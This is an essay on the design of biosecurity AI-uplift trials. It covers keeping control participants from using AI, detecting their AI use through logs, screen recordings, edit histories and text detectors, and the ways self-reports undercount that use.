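Organizers can keep control participants from using AI by supplying and supervising their computers, or they can set rules and let participants use ordinary computers. Supervision requires equipment and staff, and it works best when the whole task fits into supervised hours. Rules cost far less and suit longer work, but organizers have to trust participants they can't watch. Published biosecurity trials have used both approaches, mostly with novices, and several developers say little about what they did.

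### A supervised site with study devices

The novices in the Active Site trial attended eight weeks of sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues supplied them with Chromebooks and smartphones that gave access to the study's online tools only during sessions. For control participants, firewalls on the devices and the laboratory's network blocked every AI tool the team knew of, including the AI overviews in search results. Treatment participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but no others.

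The team also blocked email, chatrooms and messaging apps to enforce its ban on outside help. Control participants could still use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, research databases and online textbooks. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Having access to it may have made the ban easier for controls to accept, at least for hands-on work that a video can demonstrate.

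The two arms worked in separate spaces. Participants chose a morning or an afternoon session, and the statistician randomized them within each session so that both spaces had enough benches. Separating the arms kept treatment participants from passing on a model's advice to controls in the laboratory, but not from talking to them after work. Safety officers oversaw everyone in the laboratory, and software recorded which programs and websites people used.

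The firewalls worked only during laboratory sessions, which took up at most 156 of the 1,344 hours in the eight weeks. For the remaining time, at least 88% of the total, Hong and colleagues relied on participants to obey the ban on homework and on controls to obey the ban on AI. A novice who broke the rules in the evening could have arrived the next morning with a better plan.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the trial's success rate for each task:

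| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

Treatment participants also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

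The four controls who reported using AI were answering a survey given when they finished or left the study. Two said they had used an AI tool once, and two said occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. If all seven had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%, close to the 15% in the earlier calculations. Nothing suggests that they did, but the figure of 4 of 76 includes only people who reported their own use.

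A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory relied more on observation than on rules for participants' evenings. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, over about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the five controls could use only non-AI resources on the internet. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them, partly for safety and partly to stop them from copying one another. One control and three people with AI completed all the work on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three controls and four people with AI. These numbers are too small to show that AI helped, and the team doesn't say how it blocked AI or whether any control used it.

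Supervisors can also help participants. In the pilot, an expert briefly guided participants who got stuck so that everyone could try as much of the procedure as possible. This made sense in a pilot meant to find out where people fail. In a trial that estimates uplift, it could narrow the gap between the arms much as contamination does, because if controls got stuck more often, they would also get more help. The Los Alamos team recommends clear rules on when observers may step in.

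Even at a well-run site, a firewall covers only the devices and network it runs on, and a block list misses new tools and AI features that websites add later. Staff should therefore test the blocks before the first session and at regular intervals afterward, using the same kind of account and device as a control participant. They should also check that permitted sites still load, because if the filter blocks a journal or a sequence database, and treatment participants can get the same information from a model, the trial will overstate uplift.

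### Ordinary computers under rules

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, relied much more on trust. Ten people, mostly from non-technical backgrounds, answered written biology questions over two months and switched between working with and without AI from task to task. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some Python experience did longer coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single task.

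Besides the ban on language models and the "Web" tab rule, the researchers had one technical check. Treatment participants reached most of their models through a platform that logged every call, so the researchers could see whether a control participant had used it. They also gave the question sets code names to make cheating harder. All participants kept notes in a new document, ran a timer and submitted a best guess every 30 minutes.

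The researchers cannot rule out AI use outside the platform, but they consider it unlikely. They reason that most people doing written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers, and so had "little to no incentive to cheat". Written tasks paid $28 an hour and coding tasks paid $50.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the 47 people who did the coding and design tasks. They worked for up to 13 hours on tasks where a coding assistant could help a great deal, and they probably had more experience with such assistants than the other participants. People also cheat for reasons other than money, such as boredom, dislike of failing, or wanting to look competent. Looking competent probably matters more to a scientist whose peers will grade her work than to someone answering questions far outside her field.

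The results limit how much controls could have cheated. On a test of virology troubleshooting, controls scored 5.1% on average and treatment participants 27.7%. If controls who used AI did as well as the treatment group and all other controls scored zero, AI use in 18% of the control group's attempts would explain its entire score. Honest participants surely got some answers right, so the true share was probably well below 18%, unless controls who cheated benefited much less from AI than the treatment group did. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 21% for a coding task on breaking up gene fragments, where controls scored 16.7% and treatment participants 77.8%.

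The longest task, a virology design exercise, had no such ceiling, and controls scored slightly higher on it than people with AI (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers think AI had less to add because they had given the human participants the key scientific paper. The scores could also look like this if many controls had used AI, and the researchers could not use the platform's logs to tell which explanation was right. Theirs seems more likely, because there was a large gap on the gene-fragment task, which people from the same group did under the same rules. But only about 15 people did each of these tasks, so a few participants could have changed the results.

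A few participants also found some of the test questions published in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the two affected question sets and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Trials that let participants search freely should use unpublished tasks where possible, because controls may find the answers without any help from AI.

### What developers have documented

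Amazon's trial falls somewhere between the two approaches. Participants wrote attack plans in a shared online workspace during a six-hour session on the first day, and one group had another four-hour session on the second. According to Gupta and colleagues, people without the model had internet access "via a traditional search engine". Each facilitator looked after roughly 5 to 15 participants, checking in with them, solving technical problems and reviewing each plan before it went to the graders.

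A six-hour session has a clear advantage over an eight-week trial because participants can't look things up in the evenings. But a facilitator with 15 people can't watch every screen, and Gupta and colleagues don't report blocking other chatbots or checking whether controls used them. They also don't say whether the search engine showed AI overviews. According to their appendix, facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans to keep graders from guessing who had the model. This step could have exposed contamination, since such a phrase in a control participant's plan would be evidence of forbidden use. Facilitators should record any they find in control plans before deleting them.

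Anthropic says less about its trials of bioweapons planning. Controls had "basic internet resources", but the company doesn't explain how it kept them from using AI or whether it asked them afterward if they had. The two-day time limit gave participants at least one night away between working sessions, unless they stayed on site. Participants with Claude Opus 4 still scored much higher than controls, so any AI use by controls may have reduced the measured effect but didn't hide it.

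In Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot of 2024, even the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well on every task. These controls had so little room to improve that using AI could hardly have changed their results. Organizers worried about contamination should therefore also check in a pilot that the task is hard enough for outside help to matter.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is more relevant to trials with expert participants. Its virus-protocol trial spread the work over three days, which left the biologists a lot of unsupervised time if they went home, and Anthropic doesn't describe any safeguards against their using other AI tools. But Anthropic had not released the model to the public and later offered it only to a limited number of partners, so controls who cheated would almost certainly have used something weaker. Cheating would therefore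 have done less damage to the estimate of what the new model adds, but controls who used a public chatbot would still have weakened the comparison Anthropic wanted to make with the tools of 2023.

Two earlier trials provide little evidence about how biologists would behave under a no-AI rule today. RAND's 2024 study randomly assigned teams to plan biological attacks with the internet alone or with a language model as well. According to Gupta and colleagues, it had 15 teams, used models from summer 2023, and found no significant difference in the viability of the plans. OpenAI's 2024 trial, which included biologists with PhDs, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. Chatbots were then new and much weaker, so control participants were presumably less used to relying on them and had less to gain from cheating.

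### What each approach costs with experts

A supervised site suits novices because they bring little with them. But a biologist doing the two-day enzyme task described earlier would have, at her own desk, scripts she has refined for years, licensed software, annotated papers and an editor set up the way she likes it. A locked-down laptop removes all of these along with the AI.

Losing ordinary software affects both arms, but it slows the control arm more. A treatment participant can ask the model to rewrite a missing script in a few minutes, while a control might need half a day. If half a day is a quarter of the time available, the model's measured benefit will include replacing ordinary software. This error makes the model look more helpful and contamination makes it look less helpful, but the two can't be relied on to cancel out.

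Organizers can avoid most of the problem by preparing the study laptops before the trial. They can ask every participant for a list of the software and files they want, cross off anything with AI features and install the rest. Participants then need a few hours with the laptop before they learn the task. This is a lot of work for each person, but expert trials are small. With 6 or 11 controls, as in two of Anthropic's trials, organizers can set up each laptop separately and even assign a supervisor to every one or two people. Supervisors should watch both arms equally closely, because people may work harder when someone is watching.

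The artificial conditions of a supervised trial are harder to fix. Scientists usually think about a problem over days, talk to colleagues and leave it alone when they are stuck. A supervised room removes much of that from both arms, so the trial mostly tests what people can do in one go. This can overstate or understate AI's uplift, depending on the task. A model that answers instantly may be worth more under those conditions than in a project lasting months, but AI could also help most with work that takes months, such as troubleshooting a long series of failed experiments, which a two-day task leaves out.

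Cost and availability also keep supervised expert trials short. Few virologists can leave their jobs for eight weeks to work in another laboratory. Organizers therefore tend to choose tasks that take one to three days, but these may be too easy for experts or too narrow to represent the work that worries the organizers.

Letting experts use their own computers avoids most of these drawbacks. Participants keep their tools, can live anywhere and can work on a realistic problem for weeks. But their ordinary software may contain AI, and organizers usually can't install a firewall or recording software on a computer that belongs to a university or hospital. Even if everyone reports honestly, organizers may not be sure who used which AI tools. If the trial then finds that the model helps only a little, they won't know whether to believe the result.

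One possible compromise is to lend each participant a laptop and have a facilitator join by video. The organizers control the main computer, and participants work from home, so travel doesn't limit who can take part. This arrangement offers more protection than a written rule but less than a supervised room, because the organizers can't control what participants do on other devices or after the call.

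### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people will not join a trial that might stop them from using AI. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). In August 2025, it began a second experiment on how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers. Participants listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

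In February 2026, METR reported that it could no longer trust the results. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them.

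METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% among developers who had also taken part in its first study and by 4% among new recruits, but neither figure was statistically significant. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. Refusal can therefore make AI look less useful, as contamination does, even if every participant follows the rules.

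The developers in METR's study had taken up AI agents during 2025 and could point to tasks that an agent would finish in a fraction of the time. A biologist who works mostly at the bench may give up AI more easily, but one who analyzes sequencing data all day has a job much closer to that of the developers. METR expected reluctance to work without AI to grow as models improved, so its figures probably understate how reluctant programmers would be now.

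In biosecurity trials, unlike METR's experiment, the organizers choose the task, so participants can't withhold tasks they dread doing without AI. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future work. But most uplift trials assign each person to one condition for the whole study, and METR expects that design to deter even more of the people who rely on AI, since they risk losing it entirely instead of half the time.

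Refusals to work without AI are a bigger problem after random assignment than before it. Refusals before assignment don't make the arms differ, but the results then apply only to scientists who are willing to work without AI. Suppose 20 of 60 eligible biologists refuse, and they would have gained 30 points from the model, while the other 40 would gain 10. The trial will report a gain of about 10 points, although the average for all 60 is nearly 17. If people refuse after assignment, mostly controls will leave, and the remaining arms are no longer comparable.

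Organizers should describe the no-AI condition in full at screening, including that it applies in the evenings, and ask people to commit to it before they learn their assignment. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused randomization or the study rules. Counting how many people decline because of the AI restriction, and asking them how often they use AI, also helps readers judge who is missing from the trial.

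Controls might be more willing to join if they are offered the model later, as one group was in Amazon's two-day design. Biologists curious about an unreleased model would look forward to using it and have a reason to wait. The first-day plan has to be final for the main comparison, or participants may put off the hard parts until they have the AI.

### Pay, briefing and session length

None of these trials compared one safeguard with another, so advice on which ones work best rests on reasoning and on scattered experience.

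Higher pay should make it easier to recruit people who dislike working without AI. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between its two experiments and thinks this contributed to the refusals, although it attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI. It is considering higher pay for future experiments. An expert who could earn more elsewhere may not think $50 an hour is worth two frustrating days. But higher pay is a more reliable way to recruit people than to get them to follow the rules, and the Los Alamos team warns that it can attract people who care mainly about the payment or put undue pressure on people to take part.

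The form of the payment probably matters more for cheating. A bonus for good results motivates people, which makes the trial more realistic if a real attacker would be highly motivated, but it also rewards controls who secretly use AI. Hourly pay removes that reward and the reason to finish quickly, but people may not try very hard. Active Site's combination of hourly pay and a completion bonus is a good default for experts too. If a trial needs performance bonuses, it should offer them only where supervisors can see the work.

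A bonus for not using AI is risky when organizers depend on participants to report their own use, because it pays people to say they complied. Organizers should instead promise that participants won't lose anything by reporting AI use honestly, and penalize only those who hide it.

Briefing participants costs almost nothing. Many will assume that a quick question to a chatbot does no harm, so organizers should explain that it could make a dangerous model look safe. Scientists who run controlled experiments themselves should understand this immediately. The briefing should not suggest which result the organizers expect, because participants know which arm they are in and may adjust their effort to match. In a long trial, organizers should also repeat the briefing, since controls may become more convinced that AI would help them, as they did in the Active Site trial.

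Of these measures, only supervision makes cheating difficult as well as unattractive. It works best if the supervisors answer technical questions about the equipment, refer every scientific question back to the participant and write down whatever help they give. They also have to know who is in the control arm, so they should not grade the results. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators who knew the assignments collect the samples and had other people assess them.

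Shorter trials reduce both temptation and refusal, and METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments for that reason. The relevant length is the total time from when participants learn the task until they hand in their work. Active Site's sessions lasted only four hours, but participants knew their tasks for weeks. Fitting a task into a single day removes more risk than shortening the daily sessions and adding days.

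When a task has to last longer, dividing it can help. The Los Alamos team recommends procedures made of independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Dividing the task also makes overnight research less useful. If participants learn about each segment in the morning, submit it in the evening and start the next day from a standard set of materials, looking up yesterday's problem at home brings little benefit unless the answer also helps with the next segment. Experts will find this more artificial than a real project, and the trial can no longer show how early mistakes add up.

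### Choosing a set-up

All the suggestions below except the one in the last row assume that the organizers want to compare AI with ordinary internet use. In the last row, a no-AI rule would be so hard to enforce that changing the baseline makes more sense.

| Task length | Participants | Suggested set-up | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one day, at a computer | Novices | Supervised room, study devices, task revealed on arrival | Personal devices during breaks |
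| Up to one day, at a computer | Trained scientists | The same, with each person's usual non-AI software installed and time to practice | The task may be too short or too easy |
| Two or three days, at a computer | Novices | Supervised days with a separate segment for each | Reading at home that helps with later segments |
| Two or three days, at a computer | Trained scientists | The same with their own software; if they can't travel, loaned laptops and a facilitator on video | Evenings and other devices |
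| Several days or weeks, in a laboratory | Novices | One site, filtered study devices, separate rooms, no homework | Long unsupervised periods |
| Several days, in a laboratory | Trained scientists | One site, filtered study devices, close supervision, daily segments | Few experts can attend |
| Weeks, in any setting | Trained scientists | Their own workplace and usual AI tools in both arms, with only an unreleased model withheld | Shows only what the new model adds, and needs many more participants |

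## Detecting AI use from logs, recordings and submitted work

No set-up keeps every control participant away from AI at all hours, so organizers also need records that show who used it. But a scientist who asks a chatbot on her phone at home and remembers the answer leaves no trace on a study laptop. The records therefore mainly reveal accidental use and use that participants don't try hard to hide.

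### Network logs, activity trackers and browser histories

A network log lists the domains each device contacted, such as chatgpt.com, and when. A script can search it for known AI services in minutes. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the log shows that someone reached a chatbot but not what they asked. It also can't distinguish an AI overview from an ordinary page of links, since both come from Google. Some matches will be false alarms, because a coding assistant may contact its server whenever the editor is open, even if nobody uses it. The log misses phones on mobile data, which bypass the study network, and models running on a participant's own computer, which send no traffic.

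An activity tracker records which program is in the active window and for how long. Hong and colleagues used two, Veriato and Webtime Tracker. A tracker would reveal half an hour in a chatbot's desktop app, but it would count time in a word processor's AI panel as time in the word processor. Reviewers can spot an unexpected program quickly, but they usually need another record to learn what the participant did with it.

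A browser history shows what a participant searched for, because the address of a search page usually contains the query. It also shows whether she used the results page that lists only links, and what she opened next. Reviewers can rerun her searches to check for AI overviews, although the results may have changed since. Participants can delete entries or use a private window, which leaves no history, so reviewers should ask about long gaps during working hours.

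All three records take little effort to review, but their main drawback is the loss of privacy. On a scientist's own computer, the records would also capture medical searches and job applications. A study laptop or a separate browser profile used only for the task avoids most of this. Alternatively, organizers could give participants a script that reports only visits to listed AI services, so that nobody sees their other activity.

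### Screen recordings

A screen recording can show the question a participant typed, the answer she got and what she did with it. It also captures AI use inside permitted software, such as when she accepts a suggestion in a code editor. It misses anything she does on a phone, on an unrecorded monitor or while the recorder is off.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best measured example, METR's first productivity trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks from their own software projects, averaging two hours each, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. On no-AI tasks, developers could not use chatbots or any autocomplete based on a language model. They could still use search engines, so reading an AI overview didn't count as cheating.

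Developers usually recorded their screens. METR paid people who knew how to program to label 128 of the recordings, covering 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks. The labelers noted what the developer was doing, such as writing a prompt or reading an AI answer, to within about ten seconds. Their tool played the videos at five times normal speed by default. METR planned to check one submission in ten and offered a $250 bonus for accurate work.

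In Becker and colleagues' trial of AI use by developers, labelers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, or about 6%, and at least one of the three looked accidental. When developers were allowed to use AI, they didn't use it in about 16% of 44 recordings. The difference in AI use between the two conditions was therefore about 78 percentage points, and unused AI reduced it more than cheating did. The trial's main finding was that AI made developers 19% slower, and Becker and colleagues concluded that neither cheating nor unused AI was likely to explain the slowdown.

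The 6% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 54 recordings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%, and would be wider if it allowed for several recordings coming from the same developer. The labelers also started with the shortest recordings, and longer tasks give people more time to get stuck and more reason to cheat. Many developers didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. METR had also stopped working with one developer because of widespread cheating and excluded that person's work from all results, so the 6% seems to describe only the developers who remained.

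METR's participants were programmers in early 2025 who knew they were recording themselves, and their AI tools may have slowed them down. A biologist with a 2026 model has more to gain from cheating, but some of METR's precautions would also suit biology trials. For example, several developers used one editor for AI tasks and another, with no AI features, for the rest, so that they couldn't turn on an assistant by mistake.

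Reviewing every recording is practical in a small expert trial. Six controls working 16 hours each, as in the virus-protocol trial in the Mythos Preview card, would produce 96 hours of video. Watching it at five times normal speed would take about 19 hours, plus time for pausing and taking notes. In a larger trial, reviewers could search the logs first, since they are quicker to check, then watch the suspicious sessions and a random sample of the others. The random sample would let them estimate how much AI use the log search missed.

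Recordings also invade privacy more than logs do. A scientist's screen may show email, unpublished results or patient data, so organizers should record only a study device or a separate virtual desktop. The recordings may also show dangerous information and need the same protection as the participants' plans.

### Editor histories and sudden jumps in text

A document's edit history saves its earlier versions, and a keystroke log records what the participant typed, deleted and pasted. People usually write a few words at a time and correct themselves as they go, whereas an answer copied from a chatbot often appears in the document all at once. Organizers should limit keystroke logging to the answer document so that it doesn't also capture passwords and private messages.

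Some experiments restrict copying as well as recording it. In the online negotiation experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), the interface blocked copying and pasting on the task screens, which made it harder to give the material to a chatbot. Participants could paste on the screens for written answers, but the software logged the field and the number of characters. It also blocked screenshots during the preparation phase and removed participants from the study after three attempts. Participants could still get around all of these measures with a phone camera. Blocking copy and paste would also be impractical for a biologist who has to move sequences and code between programs.

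In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) used changes in the text to estimate how many controls had cheated. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to analyze a business problem and write a reply to their boss, which took about 20 minutes. The treatment arm had a chatbot built into the page. The instructions barred everyone from consulting outside sources or leaving the page, and those who left saw a reminder. Even so, 31% of controls and 19% of the treatment arm left during the task.

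The 19% who left the page already had a chatbot in front of them, so leaving doesn't prove that someone used AI. The team therefore searched the answers of the controls who left for signs of AI use, such as emojis, bullet points or leftover pieces of a chatbot conversation. It checked both the final text and the snapshots that the software had saved every minute, and found this direct evidence for 6% of all controls.

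The second rule used the largest increase in an answer's word count between consecutive snapshots. Among treatment participants, the median for this increase was 198 words for those who used the chatbot and 28 for those who didn't. The team flagged any control who left the page and whose answer grew by more than 75 words between snapshots. This rule alone flagged 12% of controls, including most of those with direct evidence of AI use, so it added 7 percentage points and brought the total to 13%. In the treatment arm, 84% used the chatbot, so AI use differed between the arms by about 71 percentage points.

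Both rules can flag participants who did not use AI. Some people like to write in bullet points, and a participant who leaves the page to draft her reply in a word processor, then pastes it in, meets both conditions of the word-count rule.

The rules can also miss people who cheat. The team chose 75 words because a quarter of the treatment participants who used the chatbot had smaller increases, so the word-count rule would miss about a quarter of controls who used AI in the same way. The rule also measures only the net increase, so someone who replaces her own 150 words with 180 from a chatbot adds just 30. The snapshots would catch a participant who pasted an AI answer and then reworded it, but not one who read the answer on her phone and typed it in. The rules could not flag the 69% of controls who never left the page. The 13% is a rough estimate, and the true figure could well be higher.

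Organizers of an expert trial shouldn't copy the 75-word limit unchanged. Scientists routinely paste from their own notes, old protocols and published methods, so large jumps would be common among people who follow the rules. A pilot with similar participants could show what normal editing looks like. If participants keep their source files, reviewers can also check where a large block of text came from.

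### Detectors of AI-written text and code

Detectors of AI-written text used to flag a lot of human writing by mistake. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. The best detectors are now far more accurate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none of 9,687 English texts by humans and caught about 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, did about as well and wrongly flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

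Other detectors are still very poor. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT was in wide use. Individual detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to 100% of the manuscripts as AI-written. Editing by a human professional raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

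Even good detectors are less accurate on text that is partly human. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that the leading models correctly labeled 77% to 81% of texts in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the false-positive rates were much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as detections. An organizer looking for occasional AI use would have to count the "mixed" labels, and so would get more false positives.

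The test closest to scientists' writing used 642 published abstracts, including some in chemistry but none in biology. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and an older version of Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, GPTZero flagged 9% and Pangram 15%, though some of those authors had probably used AI. Among chemistry abstracts from those years, the detectors flagged only 1% and 2% respectively.

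Karr and colleagues then had a model improve the wording of the abstracts. The detectors flagged 38% to 80% of these edited versions, depending on the detector and the period. They flagged fewer than 4% of the AI versions after a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing, had reworked them. So an honest scientist who uses AI to polish her English is more likely to be flagged than someone who hides AI use. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's output as weak evidence and checking it against the drafting history.

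Detectors assess the wording of a text, but investigators need to know whether AI helped with the biology. This is the main problem with detectors, and better ones wouldn't solve it. A control participant who asks a chatbot which DNA fragments to use and puts the answer in her own words has written human prose. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize AI ideas in stories that people had written themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 judged 98% of these stories correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Scientific answers would probably be harder to judge, since a correct list of reagents looks the same whether a person or an AI thought of it.

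Detectors of AI-written code are less reliable. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test with 2 million code samples from 77 models, found that detectors did especially badly on code written partly by humans, which is what a scientist with a coding assistant usually produces. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found that two specialized detectors gave almost every sample the same label, so they were right only half the time. General-purpose models did better, but their accuracy depended on which model had written the code. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) found that the false-alarm rate for the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the overall rate, and that detection was much less reliable for individual lines than for whole files.

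A detector's flag should only prompt reviewers to look at the other records. In a small control arm, one wrong decision could distort the measured rate of contamination and, if it became known, damage a scientist's reputation. Running the detector costs well under a dollar per document, but organizers shouldn't upload sensitive biological plans to an outside company to do it.

### Classifying each participant's use

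Organizers should write the rules for classifying AI use before the trial starts. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to classify a control participant as an AI user because of a high score. The table applies one possible set of rules to the enzyme-ranking task described earlier, in which controls may not use chatbots or coding assistants.

| Class | Rule | Examples |
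|---|---|---|
| None | The records are complete enough to judge and show no forbidden AI | Searches on the link-only page; use of a permitted structure predictor |
| Incidental | AI output appeared without a request and the participant didn't use it, or the request could not have affected anything the graders score | An AI overview appeared and she went back to the link-only page; a chatbot renamed her files |
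| Substantial | The participant asked AI for help with scored work, or used AI output in it | One question about which mutations make the enzyme more stable; an accepted block of ranking code |

These classes depend on the purpose of the AI use rather than the amount. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an example of a compliance rule based on amount, in which participants should use their assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. Such a cutoff may work for the treatment arm, but a similar allowance for controls would miss short, decisive conversations. A request for help with scored work counts as substantial even if the answer was useless, because reviewers often can't tell how much the answer influenced the participant.

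Reviewers shouldn't treat missing records as evidence that a participant didn't use AI. If a participant's recorder failed for an afternoon, reviewers should note the gap and classify only what they can see. Estimating how much use went unseen is a separate task.

Two people should classify each participant independently, without knowing how well anyone did, and a third can settle disagreements. The classifiers will usually be able to tell the arms apart, because the treatment arm's records are full of the model under test. Hong and colleagues had a three-member independent committee, blinded to arm, decide who had followed the trial's protocol closely enough for a separate analysis. The committee used attendance logs and task completion times rather than records of AI use, but the same arrangement would suit classifying AI use.

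The reviewers should also report how often they agreed. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting a minimum level of agreement for people who grade participants' work, and organizers could do the same for these reviewers. With only six or eleven controls, an agreement statistic would be very imprecise, so describing every disagreement is more useful.

Both arms need the same monitoring and supervision. Records from the treatment arm help reviewers interpret those from the control arm, as they did when Cruces and colleagues compared how many people in each arm left the page. Treatment participants may also use chatbots other than the one they were given, and the assigned chatbot's logs won't show that use.

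For each instance of AI use, reviewers should record the time, the tool, the purpose and what the participant did with the answer. The time shows whether the participant had already made the decision that the graders later scored. Suppose a control participant's explanation grows by 160 words in a minute and a detector flags it. Her AI use is classed as "none" if the history shows that she pasted her own methods section from an old paper, but probably as "substantial" if it shows a chatbot page just before the paste. She should have a chance to explain before the reviewers decide.

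Participants have to agree to this monitoring beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends telling them about the logging and letting them consent separately to different uses of their data. A scientist might let two reviewers watch her recordings but refuse to have them published or used to train a model. The organizers should also state in the consent form who will see the records and when the records will be deleted.

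Analysts should record the classification as an extra variable and leave each person's assigned arm unchanged. In the programming experiment in *Echoes of AI* (2025), one participant in the no-AI group admitted using AI. The researchers checked that this person's experience with AI matched that of the AI group, then moved the person's solution to that group. Moving one of 151 participants probably made little difference, but moving people according to what they chose to do undoes the random assignment.

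## Asking participants whether they used AI

Organizers usually have to ask participants about AI use that study devices don't record, such as a chatbot on a phone at home. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of staff at a US national laboratory used its in-house chatbot each month. More staff said in surveys that they had tried outside tools such as ChatGPT, which the in-house chatbot's logs would not record.

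Questions can also uncover help that participants did not seek. For example, a participant may remember reading an AI overview if the question describes one. She can also report that a colleague gave her advice, even if she doesn't know whether it came from AI.

### Why answers undercount AI use

Control participants may deny using AI because they expect to lose their pay or because they are embarrassed. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When the team asked undergraduates to explain the gap, they mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* The students may also have overestimated their peers' use, and the team did not check actual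 use.

Other people underreport without meaning to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave online participants simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group predicted they would use it on only 33%. This suggests that people don't notice how readily they turn to AI for small things, although the study compared use with predictions rather than memories. A scientist could easily forget one question she asked a chatbot three weeks ago, and she may never have thought of an AI overview as AI.

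### How much use goes unreported

The largest recent comparison of self-reported and recorded AI use covers paid participants in online research, few of whom are likely to be scientists. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 504 workers on the recruitment site Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The team also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records. Based on a language model's classification of the conversations, 68.4% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

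About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the people who shared their histories, and no other surveyed worker used AI, about 43% of the survey group had used it on a study, roughly four times the share who said so. This estimate is rough because it compares different people, and because the model classified about 31 submissions per person, so a single error could count a non-user as a user. Forgetting probably explains much of the gap, because most users had rarely used ChatGPT on their submissions. Only 13.5% of the 408 had used it on at least 2% of them.

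In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) compared participants' answers about AI use with their behavior. They gave 250 US participants a short survey about drones, recorded copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 people recruited through Prolific said yes, although five had pasted text in ways that suggested AI use. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, another recruitment site, 19 of the 49 people who took the standard version said yes. Xu and Malkin suspected 41 of the 49 of using AI, including those 19, so fewer than half of the suspected users admitted it. Some of the admissions may have been false, since inattentive people sometimes click at random.

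The way organizers ask also affects the answers they get. In an online experiment described in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), 13 of 208 participants reported using a tool like ChatGPT to write descriptions. When a second question gave participants an incentive to answer, 29 said their text might be judged AI-generated, including 13 who had never pasted anything. But some of the 29 may have just thought their own writing sounded like a chatbot's.

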